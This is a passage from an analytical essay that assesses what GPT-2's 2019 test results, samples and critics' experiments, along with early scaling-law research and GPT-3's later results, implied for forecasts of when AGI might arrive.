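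The researchers tested translation in a similar way, typing several English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French translation, then a new English sentence and an equals sign. From English to French, GPT-2 scored 5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation on which 100 is a perfect match. That is slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. GPT-2 did better translating into English, where it could draw on its command of the language, but the results could be fluent and wrong. Given a French sentence about a man whose free hernia operation would let him work again, it wrote of an "operation gratuity" that "would not allow him to travel". The researchers were surprised that it could translate at all, because they had tried to remove foreign-language pages from the training text. Only about 10 megabytes of French remained, roughly a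 five-hundredth of what comparable translation research used.

On factual questions such as who wrote *The Origin of Species*, GPT-2 was right 4.1% of the time. The human figure in the table is only anecdotal, since it comes from Alec Radford trying 100 of the questions himself and getting 14 right. GPT-2's probabilities were a good guide to its accuracy, which is more interesting than the low average. On the 1% of questions where it was most confident, it was right 63% of the time. Its confident mistakes included naming California as the largest US state and Montana as the state on Montana's western border.

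GPT-2 was good at predicting text, fair at reading comprehension, and poor at summarising, translating and recalling facts. Radford and colleagues considered its zero-shot performance far from usable in practice. For a forecaster, the way people gave it tasks mattered more than these scores. An AGI would have to do work that nobody had prepared it for, and a few typed words could switch GPT-2 from one task to another. But when a summary is no better than random sentences, it is hard to tell whether the system is summarising badly or imitating the look of a summary.

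### A selected sample and the unselected ones

The best-known sample of GPT-2's writing begins with two sentences a person wrote about the discovery, in an unexplored valley in the Andes, of unicorns that speak perfect English. GPT-2 added nine paragraphs in the style of a news report.

Much of the story is coherent. GPT-2 introduces an expert, Dr. Jorge Pérez, and gives him a post at a university in La Paz, a city in the Andes. Pérez remains in the same role throughout, as he explores the valley, finds the herd, comments on its speech and speculates about its origins. The story follows the conventions of science news, including a closing caution that only DNA tests could settle the matter. The prompt mentions once that the unicorns speak English, and the story returns to this near the end.

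GPT-2's text keeps its names, topic and style consistent over several hundred words, but its sentences contradict one another. The animals are named "Ovid's Unicorn" after their distinctive horn, though Ovid was a poet, and the next sentence gives them four horns. They are new to science, yet their discovery solves a mystery almost two centuries old. The explorers climb a peak on foot and then see the herd from the air, while standing close enough to touch the horns. The text also suggests that the unicorns may have arisen when a human met a unicorn, which assumes that unicorns already existed.

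Radford and colleagues labelled this sample as the best of ten. Suppose that a model writes an acceptable piece with probability q on each attempt. The chance of at least one acceptable piece in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

In ten attempts, a model that succeeds half the time will almost certainly produce at least one good sample (99.9%), but a model that succeeds one time in ten will also produce one 65% of the time. A good sample chosen from ten is therefore only about one and a half times as likely to come from the better model, compared with five times for a good sample drawn at random. A selected sample can show that a model is able to write that well, but it is poor evidence of how often the model does so, and most paid work depends on reliability.

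OpenAI disclosed in its announcement that staff had hand-chosen the samples and that a good one took a few tries. It also said that GPT-2 wrote reasonable text about half the time on topics common in its training data, such as Brexit, and could do badly on technical topics. Newspapers and magazines also selected what they printed. When *The Economist* published an interview with GPT-2 in December 2019, it discarded four less coherent or less amusing answers for each one it printed.

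The GPT-2 paper also included unselected samples. The researchers chose web articles at random from text that GPT-2 had not seen in training, gave it a long opening passage from each and printed its continuation. Nearly all the continuations are grammatical and match the style of the original, but their facts are unreliable. GPT-2 continued a fashion blog as a fashion blog and a history of an army company as more entries in the same format. One of those entries describes a Captain Dall, born in 1829 "during the Revolution", who joins the army in 1836, at seven, and is later promoted from captain to second lieutenant, a lower rank. In a passage on medieval Spain, GPT-2 correctly wrote that Granada was the last Muslim state and that the period ended in 1492, but it also wrote that a king called Ferdinand IX won the Battle of Poitiers in 1189.

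These samples show that GPT-2 wrote fluently even when nobody selected its best output, but much of its apparent good sense depended on that selection. GPT-2 also wasn't mostly copying its training text. It could recite the Gettysburg Address, which appeared about 40 times in that text, but its samples shared fewer eight-word sequences with the text than new articles by people did.

### What outsiders could check in 2019

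Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, pointed out in *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?* (Mitchell, 2019) that OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model kept others from verifying its test scores, since they would need its parameters and data to do so. Jeremy Howard, one of the developers of ULMFiT, raised a broader problem the day after the announcement. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), he argued that people cannot learn the limits of a tool they cannot use, because it remains abstract to them. He estimated that building a copy would cost roughly $100,000, allowing for trial and error, which was too much for many small organisations.

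GPT-2 became easier to scrutinize in steps. In May, OpenAI released about 250,000 samples for each combination of model size (there were four) and sampling method. These let anyone measure how often the full model contradicted itself, but the public still could not choose the prompts. OpenAI also gave selected partners access to the larger models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) notes that outside testers in such arrangements may fear losing their early access if they publish unflattering results. According to Mitchell, two graduate students at Brown University released their own copy of the full model in August, which they had trained on Google's computers with free research credits. OpenAI released its full version in November.

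For most of 2019, public opinion rested on selected samples and on scores that OpenAI had measured itself, which could lead people to overrate or underrate the model. Some readers took the best samples as typical, while others suspected a publicity stunt and dismissed the results. Mitchell tested a version with half the parameters of the full model. She prompted it with the claim that vaccines cause autism and needed several attempts to get a coherent passage. The one she published cites two real scientific papers on unrelated subjects and ends by stating that vaccines may not cause autism. In another trial, the model wrote that boiling water turns into iced water.

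### How much the fluency was worth

Howard said that academic language researchers reacted mostly negatively to GPT-2. Many thought that it was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it to attract attention. He agreed that it contained no real advance in method, since it was mainly a larger version of GPT-1, but he still thought it was important. He argued that the hard part in technology is often showing that something is possible at all, and that GPT-2 had shown something different in kind from earlier systems.

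The two sides were partly answering different questions. A reviewer judging a paper's novelty can fairly give little credit for making a known system bigger. But a forecaster wants to know what existing ideas can achieve, and a large improvement without a new idea is more informative about that because it can be repeated without another discovery.

The blogger Sarah Constantin concluded that GPT-2's fluent text could pass for human writing only with people who were not concentrating. The published samples seemed entirely normal when she skimmed them, but when she concentrated, she found absurdities in most of them. In a story about a resurrected John F. Kennedy, for example, scientists take a sample from his upper chest to reconstruct his brain, and a human brain measures one and a half cubic centimetres. Some of her acquaintances could not find anything wrong even when she asked them to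 look. She noticed the errors in a passage on Spanish history, which interested her, but none in one about a video game, which did not.

This is a few people's experience rather than an experiment, but it shows a real problem with judging a system by its prose. Readers assume that a writer had something in mind, and they overlook sentences that don't fit. Short texts give them even less to overlook. Mitchell recalled a program from the 1990s that invented titles for scientific papers using little more than a table of which word tends to follow which. The titles were plausible, but anything longer quickly became nonsense. GPT-2's advance over that program was that it could seem to make sense for a page.

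Constantin's point can also make GPT-2 look more significant. She cited the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued that much human talk, including many student essays, also consists of phrases that usually go together. If so, a system without much understanding could produce some of what people write. Routine prose would then be automated sooner, but work in which someone checks whether the argument is right would not.

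The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist made the strongest case that GPT-2's fluency mattered in itself. Around 2001, psychologists were still debating whether neural networks could learn the English past tense, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had reviewed 21 networks built for that purpose alone. GPT-2, a single system trained only on text, formed past tenses, made verbs agree with their subjects, nested clauses and imitated an author's style. After further training on novels by Vladimir Nabokov, it produced passages that nostalgebraist thought worthy of him.

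Marcus had objected in September 2019 that this kind of network has no direct way of handling compositionality, which is how the meaning of a phrase depends on its parts and their arrangement. In nostalgebraist's view, this meant that either GPT-2 handled compositionality indirectly or good writing requires much less of it than linguists had believed. Both would be important discoveries about language. The argument does not depend on GPT-2 being intelligent, and nostalgebraist agreed that it knew nothing about the world. GPT-2 also had mixed results on a test that young children pass, forming the plural of an invented word such as "wug", even though it could apparently do the harder task of writing well.

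GPT-2 showed forecasters that writing fluently requires less intelligence than it had seemed to. Learning syntax from raw text removed one obstacle to AGI, but it also made fluent writing a weaker sign of the abilities that usually accompany it in people.

### Whether GPT-2 had a model of the world

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thought that a system could not learn so much about language without learning something about the world. *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (Alexander, 2019) discusses a sample that GPT-2 wrote from one sentence about Legolas and Gimli, two characters from *The Lord of the Rings*, attacking a band of orcs. GPT-2 added Aragorn, Gandalf and the Ring, and described a battle that the heroes win and the solemn speeches they give afterwards. The details were inconsistent: Gimli is in the middle of the battle but takes no part in it, and the number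 of Rings changes.

Alexander compared this to a dream and suggested a reason for the likeness. On one theory in neuroscience, the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and builds a model of the world by correcting its errors. In sleep, the predictions continue without correction. GPT-2 also learned by predicting, and once it has a prompt, it continues with nothing outside the text to correct it. He wrote that perhaps a weak prediction machine sounds like this, whether it is a sleeping brain or the best AI of 2019. In a later post he added that people also write by blending what they have read, and differ from GPT-2 only in blending it more finely.

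Alexander presented the comparison with dreams as speculation, and similar outputs are weak evidence of similar processes. The sample may also have a simpler explanation. Texts that mention Legolas usually mention Aragorn, so a system could mention Aragorn by association, without storing anything about who he is. Telling the two explanations apart requires cases where the usual associations give the wrong answer.

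Mitchell reported one such test. In July 2019, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI showed that word associations alone could solve some Winograd schemas. "Predators", for example, occurs near "lions" more often than near "zebras". On a new set of puzzles without such clues, GPT-2 scored 51%, about the same as guessing. Mitchell did not say which size of GPT-2 they tested, and only the two smaller versions were public in July, so the use of a smaller model may partly explain the drop from the full model's 70.7%. The result still undermines GPT-2's record Winograd score as evidence of common sense. Mitchell also concluded that GPT-2 had no world models whatsoever, but one test of pronouns cannot establish that.

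Marcus tested GPT-2 more directly in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020. He typed the beginnings of simple situations and let GPT-2 finish them. The essay appeared just after the period in question, but anyone could have run the same prompts in December 2019. He first credited GPT-2 with a major advance in fluency, with sticking to topics and characters, and with coping with spelling mistakes. Given *I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent*, it continued with "Greek", and it also named the right languages for Rome and Shanghai.

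GPT-2 did much worse when the answer depended on what had happened in the text. When Marcus described putting two trophies on a table and adding another, it gave the total as five. It gave 24 as the number of cookies on four plates that held one cookie each. Given the premises that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, it produced the conclusion that A is bigger than B, which repeats the first premise. It also made mistakes about less famous places, writing that people from Mykonos spoke Creole and people from Hamburg spoke English. When Marcus wrote that a man came from Delphi and that Delphi is in Greece, it gave the man's language as Greek, Latin or "Coptic Arabic" on different attempts. These errors occurred even where no numbers were involved, although Facebook's chief AI scientist had dismissed an earlier version of the criticism as a quirk of numbers. GPT-2 scored about 20.6%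 on a trial benchmark that Marcus presented in December 2019.

Marcus chose which failures to include in his essay, so they may be as unrepresentative as the successes chosen for the announcement. The benchmark score and his statement that GPT-2 failed more often than not partly answer this objection, although he gave no human score for comparison. Some of his prompts were also unfair to a system that predicts text. He counted it as an error when GPT-2 wrote that someone who grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, spoke fluent Spanish. But people rarely mention that they speak the language everyone around them speaks, so "Spanish" is a sensible prediction. The same defense doesn't apply to GPT-2's errors about the trophies and cookies.

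The evidence fits a position between Alexander's and Mitchell's. GPT-2 had absorbed many facts about the world, and its confidence in an answer helped indicate whether the answer was right. Its main weakness was keeping track of a particular situation, as its errors with cookies, horns and Captain Dall's career suggest. Assistants, engineers and scientists need that ability nearly all the time, because the situations they face never quite match the textbook.

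### From predicting text to general intelligence

GPT-2 was trained to predict the next word, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told *The New Yorker* in October 2019 that a machine with enough data and computing power to do this perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus replied that prediction is only one part of understanding. People understand sentences they could never have predicted, such as Shakespeare's comparison of a person to a summer's day.

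That example shows that one can understand without predicting, but it doesn't refute Sutskever's claim that one cannot predict perfectly without understanding. To predict the number after *I put two trophies on a table, and then add another, the total number is*, a system must somehow add two and one. A different weakness of Sutskever's claim is that no real system predicts perfectly. Timelines depend on how much understanding comes with the level of prediction that developers can afford, and on whether predicting text also teaches abilities that text seldom displays, such as carrying a project through over several months. GPT-2 offered a little evidence on the first question and almost none on the second.

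Marcus thought the evidence was already negative. GPT-2 was trained on enormous amounts of data with almost no built-in knowledge of language or objects, and its knowledge was still superficial and unreliable. He concluded it was time to invest in different approaches. Mitchell allowed that more layers and more data might produce a machine that converses well without understanding anything, but she would have bet against it. According to Radford and colleagues, GPT-2 was not close to the limit of its method, because even the largest model was still improving when they stopped training. This weakens both Marcus's and Mitchell's doubts.

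Later models provide a partial answer that was not available in 2019. After OpenAI released GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, a reader tried several of Marcus's questions on it and posted the transcript in a comment on the 2020 blog post *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* GPT-3 correctly stated that A is bigger than C and that a falling anvil would crush a foot, but it wrongly counted eight cookies on three plates. The reader had framed the exchange as a conversation with the physicist Stephen Hawking, so the framing, as well as the model's size, may have improved the answers.

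In June 2022, Alexander tried nine of the failed prompts, in their original wording, on a newer version of GPT-3. He reported in *My Bet* that it got between five and seven right. Its correct completions included three trophies, four cookies, and Greek as the language of people from Mykonos. Another prompt describes someone who leaves their keys in a pub and goes home. GPT-2 had placed the keys on an "old genie" in a tower in England, while GPT-3 placed them in the owner's purse, which was also wrong but more plausible.

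Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that retesting only the questions a model had failed can reveal improvement but never deterioration. They re-ran all the questions they had written for the original GPT-3, including those it had answered correctly, and found that its success rate had risen only from 45% to 50%. Because they wrote these questions for GPT-3, the results do not measure the improvement since GPT-2, which Marcus accepted was genuine. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 succeeded on 15 of Marcus's later problems. Published prompts can end up in a later model's training data, but a commenter on the post reworded a couple of the problems and found that GPT-4 did just as well.

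Most of the specific errors that Marcus found turned out not to be permanent limits of the method. His broader doubt was harder to settle, and people could accept what GPT-2 had achieved and still share it. In a later essay, *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist, who had forcefully defended GPT-2's importance, doubted that affordable increases in size would keep making such models more intelligent. In December 2019, an observer who saw GPT-2 miscount trophies could not tell from that error alone whether the model needed more training or lacked an ability that no amount of training would supply. Comparing models of different sizes was the best available way to find out.

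## Performance against size: what could be extrapolated in 2019

Two systems with the same test score can have very different prospects. Suppose both score 63% on a test, but at a tenth of their present size the first also scored 63% and the second scored 48%. The developers of the second system have much more reason to make it ten times larger again. Scaling curves, which plot performance against model size, training data or computing power, show this difference.

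Such curves also matter to forecasters because companies can plan purchases of chips in a way they can't plan discoveries. If performance rises steadily with size, predicting when AGI will arrive becomes partly a matter of predicting spending. This works only if the curve continues beyond the last measured point and the measured performance is related to general intelligence. Both conditions were uncertain in 2019.

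### GPT-2's four sizes

OpenAI's four models shared a design and a training text and differed mainly in size. Radford and colleagues described the improvement across tasks as log-linear, which means that multiplying the size by a given factor adds about the same number of points each time.

| Parameters | LAMBADA, last word (% right) | Missing noun in a children's book (% right) | Penn Treebank (perplexity, lower is better) |
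|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 46.0 | 87.7 | 65.9 |
| 345 million | 55.5 | 92.4 | 47.3 |
| 762 million | 60.1 | 93.5 | 40.3 |
| 1,542 million | 63.2 | 93.3 | 35.8 |

Over this 13-fold range, accuracy on LAMBADA rose by 17 points, or about 15 points for each tenfold increase in size. Improvement was already slowing, from about 20 points per tenfold increase between the two smallest models to about 10 between the two largest. Some slowing is inevitable on a test with a maximum of 100%, but the share of errors eliminated by a tenfold increase also fell, from about a third to just under a quarter. On the children's book test, the three largest models scored within about a point of each other and not far below the human score of 96%, so there was little room left to improve.

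Scores on factual questions improved the most in relative terms but were also the lowest. The full model answered 5.3 times as many correctly as the smallest one, a rise from about 0.8% to 4.1%. This could fairly be called either a fivefold gain or a gain of about three percentage points, and the two descriptions lead to very different forecasts.

Radford and colleagues also reported that all four models "still underfit WebText", their collection of web pages. A network overfits when it lowers its error on its training text by memorising passages. Its predictions then keep improving on that text but stop improving on text it has not seen, and the usual remedy is more data. GPT-2, by contrast, performed similarly on training text and unseen text, and improved on both as the models grew. Longer training was still helping too.

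GPT-2 underfit its training data, so the 8 million documents contained regularities that even 1.5 billion parameters had not captured. OpenAI could expect better predictions from a larger network, or from training the same one for longer, without a new idea or much new text. It could not tell from the underfitting how much better the predictions would become, or whether the model would improve at anything other than prediction.

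### Power laws before GPT-2

Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had already measured curves of this kind on a larger scale. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, used about 50 years of graphics-processor time to find out how error falls as training data grows. They tested translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and in every case they found a power law:

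ε(m) = α mᵝ

Here m is the amount of training data, ε is the error on new examples, α is a constant, and β is a negative number that sets how quickly the error falls as m grows. For language models that predict words, β was about −0.066. Their error is the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

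A later paper from the same company supplies the numbers for a worked example. Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, put α at 13.0 and the data behind the best existing model at 768 million words. The formula then gives a loss of

13.0 × 768,000,000^(−0.066) ≈ 3.37

or a perplexity of 29. With 100 times as much text, the loss shrinks by a factor of 100^(−0.066), or 0.74, to about 2.49. The perplexity falls to 12. To halve the original loss, it would need about 36,000 times as much text. Progress along such a curve is dependable and very expensive.

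Hestness and colleagues also compared two quite different kinds of recurrent network in their 2017 paper. One had a lower error, but the errors of both fell at almost exactly the same rate as the training data grew. Better designs shifted the curve down without making it steeper. With an exponent of −0.066, a design that lowers the loss by 5% is worth roughly a doubling of the data. If that pattern held for transformers, a new architecture would bring a given performance forward but would not change the proportional increase in data needed for each further improvement.

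Hestness and colleagues had mainly varied the amount of data, choosing a suitable network for each amount. In September 2019, *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* gave a single formula for error as a function of both data and model size, covering language modelling and image classification. A researcher could fit it to small experiments and predict the result of a large one. The formula implies that increasing only the model size or only the data eventually stops helping, because the other limits further improvement.

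In the GPT-2 paper, Radford and colleagues cited the 2017 results and wrote that their own, though much noisier, suggested that similar trends held for particular tasks and continued past a billion parameters.

### Computing power and an essay about it

To turn a scaling curve into dates, an observer needed to know how fast computing for AI was growing. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the computing used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years would have produced a sevenfold increase. Training a network 100 times as large on the same amount of text takes about 100 times as much computing. If the 3.4-month doubling continued, the computing used in the largest runs would grow that much in about two years.

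Under the heading *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, OpenAI attributed most of the growth to developers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. It estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars to buy, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware. OpenAI concluded that it would be a mistake to be confident the trend would stop soon, but that past growth was not enough to predict how long it would last.

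Those two figures limit how long the growth could last. At constant prices, tenfold growth a year would take a $5 million purchase to the full trillion in a little over five years. Cheaper chips would delay this, but not for long at this rate of growth. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the rate astoundingly fast and asked what would follow if it continued. A forecaster could therefore count on rapid growth for a few years, but not on its lasting until 2050, when many researchers expected AGI.

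A month after GPT-2's announcement, the computer scientist Rich Sutton gave a historical reason to expect gains from more computing. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argued that researchers repeatedly build human knowledge into their systems, which helps for a while, but that general methods using more computing eventually do better. In chess, massive search beat the world champion in 1997 while many specialists were still trying to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In vision, networks that learned their own features replaced hand-designed ones.

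Sutton's essay does not mention BERT or GPT-2, although both fit its pattern, and it contains no curve to extrapolate. Its examples, which Sutton chose, are evidence about which kind of method tends to win, but not about when. The 20 years between the computer victories in chess and Go show how long success in one domain can take to reach another. The roboticist Rodney Brooks disagreed within a week in a reply titled *A Better Lesson* (2019).

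### The first models beyond GPT-2

The most direct test available in 2019 was to train a larger model. That year, NVIDIA's Megatron reached 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2, and Google's T5 reached 11 billion. Developers fine-tuned T5 on labelled examples, so its scores cannot be used to extend GPT-2's curve, but it answered 94.8% of SuperGLUE's cause-and-effect questions correctly, compared with 71% for BERT.

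Megatron predicted the next word, as GPT-2 did, but its result was less encouraging. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, gives figures that put Megatron at about 66.5% on LAMBADA. Extrapolating GPT-2's average rate of improvement with size gives about 74.5% for a model of Megatron's size, and even the slower rate between GPT-2's two largest versions gives nearly 71%. Microsoft's Turing-NLG, with 17 billion parameters, reached only 68.0% in early 2020. Plotted against model size, these scores would have shown a flattening curve.

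OpenAI's GPT-3 results later showed that this appearance was misleading. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained alongside GPT-3 scored 70.3%, more than either Megatron or Turing-NLG. Something other than size, perhaps the training text or the length of training, must have limited the scores of those two larger models. Results from different laboratories do not form a clean scaling curve, but in December 2019 they were the only results for models with more than 1.5 billion parameters.

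### Reasons not to extend the curve

A sceptic at the end of 2019 could start by objecting that the measured range was short. GPT-2's sizes covered little more than one order of magnitude (a factor of ten). Extending the curve by two more orders of magnitude meant projecting across almost twice the measured range, based on four models from one laboratory. The Baidu experiments covered a wider range, from 0.1% to 40% of a billion-word collection, but they used recurrent networks and measured prediction rather than performance on tasks.

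The low absolute scores were a second obstacle. On factual questions, GPT-2 gained about three percentage points per tenfold increase in size. If that log-linear trend had continued, the model would have needed to be about 500 million times larger to reach 30%, the lower end of what specialised systems already achieved. Optimism about that task therefore required believing that the trend would steepen.

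Data and money also looked like serious constraints. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness et al.) estimated that a recurrent network would need 23.8 billion parameters and 77 billion words of text, roughly ten times what GPT-2 had, to come close to the estimated limit on how well English words can be predicted. One pass through the text would take about 84 years on a single fast chip. With several improvements to design and training, 2,048 chips could do it in about a week. A model that predicted individual letters would need 146 billion parameters and 9,600 years on one chip.

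The web held enough words, but many were of little use. Radford and colleagues had avoided Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, because so many of its documents were unintelligible. However, a large technology company could run 2,048 chips for a week, and the Baidu researchers themselves expected models to easily reach hundreds of billions of parameters.

Finally, Hestness and colleagues expected every power law to flatten eventually into a region of irreducible error, where the remaining uncertainty lies in the data itself and no model can do better. They had not reached that region in any real application, so they could not say where it began. Their word models had departed from the power law at 10% of the available data, though careful retuning brought them most of the way back. OpenAI also noted that from 2014 to 2016, larger training runs had limited value because adding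 chips brought diminishing returns.

Anyone extending the curve in 2019 had to trust a regularity that nobody could explain. Existing theory predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, far steeper than the −0.07 to −0.35 that Baidu's researchers found. According to *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), later theoretical work explained the power laws but still not why error levels off.

### What arrived in 2020

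Two papers supplied much of what was missing, and both came too late for an observer at the end of 2019.

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did for transformers what the Baidu group had done for recurrent networks, with far more control. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (not counting those that represent the vocabulary) on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When neither data nor training time was the limit, loss depended on the number of parameters N as

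L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Each doubling of model size therefore multiplies the loss by 0.95. Similar laws held for data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for compute, with an exponent of 0.050.

Kaplan and colleagues answered several questions that the results from GPT-2's four model sizes had left open. The trend was smooth over six orders of magnitude in size, so the straight stretch in GPT-2's results was unlikely to be an accident. The network's shape hardly mattered. A network with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design. Loss on other kinds of text improved in step with loss on the training text. A model eight times as large needed only about five times as much text to avoid overfitting.

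They also calculated how to divide a fixed amount of computing, and recommended spending most of any increase on larger models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that this advice led to models of GPT-3's size. But their own largest model was no larger than GPT-2. They had extended the curve to tiny models but not to larger ones, and they warned that it must flatten eventually.

In May 2020, Brown and colleagues reported training eight GPT-3 models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They found that the relation between loss and compute continued for two more orders of magnitude, with only a slight departure from the earlier trend. They tested the models on more than two dozen sets of tasks, usually in three ways: with instructions alone, with one worked example in the prompt, and with as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. None of these methods changed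 the models' parameters.

### Carrying GPT-2's curve to GPT-3's size

GPT-3 has 113 times as many parameters as GPT-2, so it is a fair test of how accurate a hundredfold extrapolation would have been. The accuracy depends on the rule used to extend the curve. The predictions below use only GPT-2's LAMBADA scores.

| Rule | Accuracy predicted at 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| Straight line, average rate over all four sizes | 95% |
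| Straight line, rate between the two largest sizes | 84% |
| Errors fall by a constant share per tenfold increase, average over all four sizes | 82% |
| The same, share taken from the two largest sizes | 79% |
| **GPT-3's actual score, no examples** | **76.2%** |

All four rules were too optimistic. The log-linear extrapolation overshot by 19 points, while a careful forecaster who noticed the slowing and worked with the error rate would have missed by less than three. GPT-3 scored 86.4% when the prompt included examples that made clear the answer should be a single last word. This change to the prompt raised the score by ten points, almost as much as the whole increase in size did.

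Factual questions showed the opposite pattern. A straight line from GPT-2's scores predicts about 10% at GPT-3's size. If each tenfold increase in size instead multiplies the score by a constant factor, the prediction is 87%. GPT-3 scored 14.6% without examples in its prompt and 29.9% with them. The second figure is the better comparison because GPT-2's prompt also included examples. Both predictions were reasonable, but the first was too low by a factor of about three and the second too high by about the same factor.

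A third check is how well the models predict text from Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. A power law through the losses of the smallest and largest GPT-2 models implies a perplexity of about 15 for a model of GPT-3's size. GPT-3 reached 20.5, which was worse than the extrapolation but still a large improvement on GPT-2's 35.8.

GPT-3 was larger than GPT-2 and was also trained on much more text, including Wikipedia, which Radford and colleagues had removed from GPT-2's training data. The extra text seems to have made little difference on LAMBADA, since a model with 1.3 billion parameters from the GPT-3 series scored 63.6%, almost the same as GPT-2. On factual questions, the same small model scored 9.7% with examples, more than twice GPT-2's score, so part of GPT-3's gain there came from better data or training.

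Pessimistic extrapolations from 2019 could also fail. Zellers and colleagues estimated that human-level performance on HellaSwag would take a billion processor-hours, assuming that methods did not improve. Methods did improve, and a year later the best fine-tuned system scored 85.6%, ten points below human performance, according to Brown and colleagues.

### What no curve provided

Even a forecaster who had predicted GPT-3's loss exactly would not have known what the model could do. OpenAI's 13-billion-parameter model solved two-digit additions and subtractions only about half the time, and harder arithmetic less than 10% of the time. GPT-3 got 100% of two-digit additions, 80% of three-digit additions and 94% of three-digit subtractions right. The loss fell smoothly, with no sign of where this improvement would occur. No model in the series, including GPT-3, could read a word spelled backwards.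 Even with examples, GPT-3 also did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

The most important new ability was learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes both this ability and performing tasks from instructions alone as "mostly absent" in GPT-2. That understates GPT-2's reading comprehension, but its performance curves did give little sign of how much a larger model would gain from examples.

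A timeline also required knowing what loss would correspond to AGI, and nobody knew. Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) explains why average loss is a poor guide. Readers would easily notice the difference between a model that chooses "he" or "she" at random and one that always matches the pronoun to the person's name. Yet that difference changes the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, while people predicting English text manage about 0.7 bits in total. A model learns common regularities first, so by the time its loss is low, the remaining errors are rare and involve such things as whether a character in a story is still alive.

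On this view, the last small reductions in loss require the most intelligence, which fits Sutskever's claim about perfect prediction but doesn't indicate when AGI would arrive. The Baidu projections included a target loss and an estimate of what reaching it would require, but the target was based on the predictability of English, not on any ability a model would need. Gwern asked what abilities a further 30% reduction in loss would bring after GPT-3. He answered "I don't know" and added that, as far as he could tell, nobody else did either.

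The third unknown was whether anyone would pay to train a much larger model. Howard had estimated that copying GPT-2 would cost about $100,000, and Gwern reports an estimate of about $5 million for GPT-3. A large company could easily afford that, but it would have to be confident of the result before spending the money. By late October 2020, five months after GPT-3, Gwern knew of no other model that had even passed Turing-NLG's 17 billion parameters.

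The trend in *AI and compute* could not settle this question. Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day). By Gwern's comparison, this was only twice OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program of 2017. The trend, a doubling every 3.4 months, would have produced a several-hundredfold increase in that time. Although the general trend did not continue, language models kept growing quickly because they had started well below the largest experiments.

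### Whether researchers ignored the evidence

In "The Scaling Hypothesis", Gwern took GPT-3's success as evidence that intelligence comes from applying simple networks and learning methods to varied data on a large enough scale. On this view, more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as developers enlarge the networks. A few people had made similar claims for years. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that computing power to rival a human would become affordable in the 2020s.

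According to Gwern, most experts dismissed the idea with calm authority. He wrote that they considered only the ways it could fail, made no falsifiable numerical predictions, and did not change their minds when systems they had thought impossible appeared. He concluded that researchers did not base their forecasts on a coherent model of AI progress.

Part of this criticism applies to 2019. Baidu's power laws had been public for more than a year when GPT-2 appeared, and the GPT-2 paper cited them. Researchers who said that larger models would soon stop improving were also extrapolating, usually without a curve to support their claim. The published curves gave better grounds for expecting further gains in prediction than for expecting those gains to stop soon.

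But Gwern was writing after GPT-3, and his essay shows that the earlier evidence had been much weaker. He admits that GPT-3 surprised him. Megatron, T5, Turing-NLG and several similar models had led him to think that the curves were starting to bend, even though he could read Kaplan and colleagues by then, and he had expected that growth beyond about 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. He had never found the argument from prediction to intelligence convincing, because the necessary scale might have been impossibly large. He says he knows of no one who predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's abilities would appear at the scale they did.

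The Baidu group comes closest to an exception. It had projected models of about the right size, but it projected their loss, not whether they could learn from examples or do arithmetic. If in early 2020 a sympathetic reader who followed this research closely expected the curve to bend, then a researcher who was unsure in December 2019 was not ignoring the evidence, though one who was sure it would bend had much less excuse.

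## How large a change in timelines the evidence supported

A researcher who was unsure in December 2019 whether the curves would continue could still have changed her AGI forecast. The size of the change should have depended on how probable the results were if AGI was near, compared with if it was far.

An observation shortens a timeline only to the extent that it is likelier in a world where AGI is near. In terms of odds (the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false), the rule is

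odds of near AGI after = odds before × P(E | near) / P(E | far)

Here E is the evidence, and the fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If a result is equally likely in both worlds, the ratio is 1 and the forecast does not change, however impressive the result is.

The same rule in another form shows why expected results count for little:

P(near | E) = P(near) × P(E | near) / P(E)

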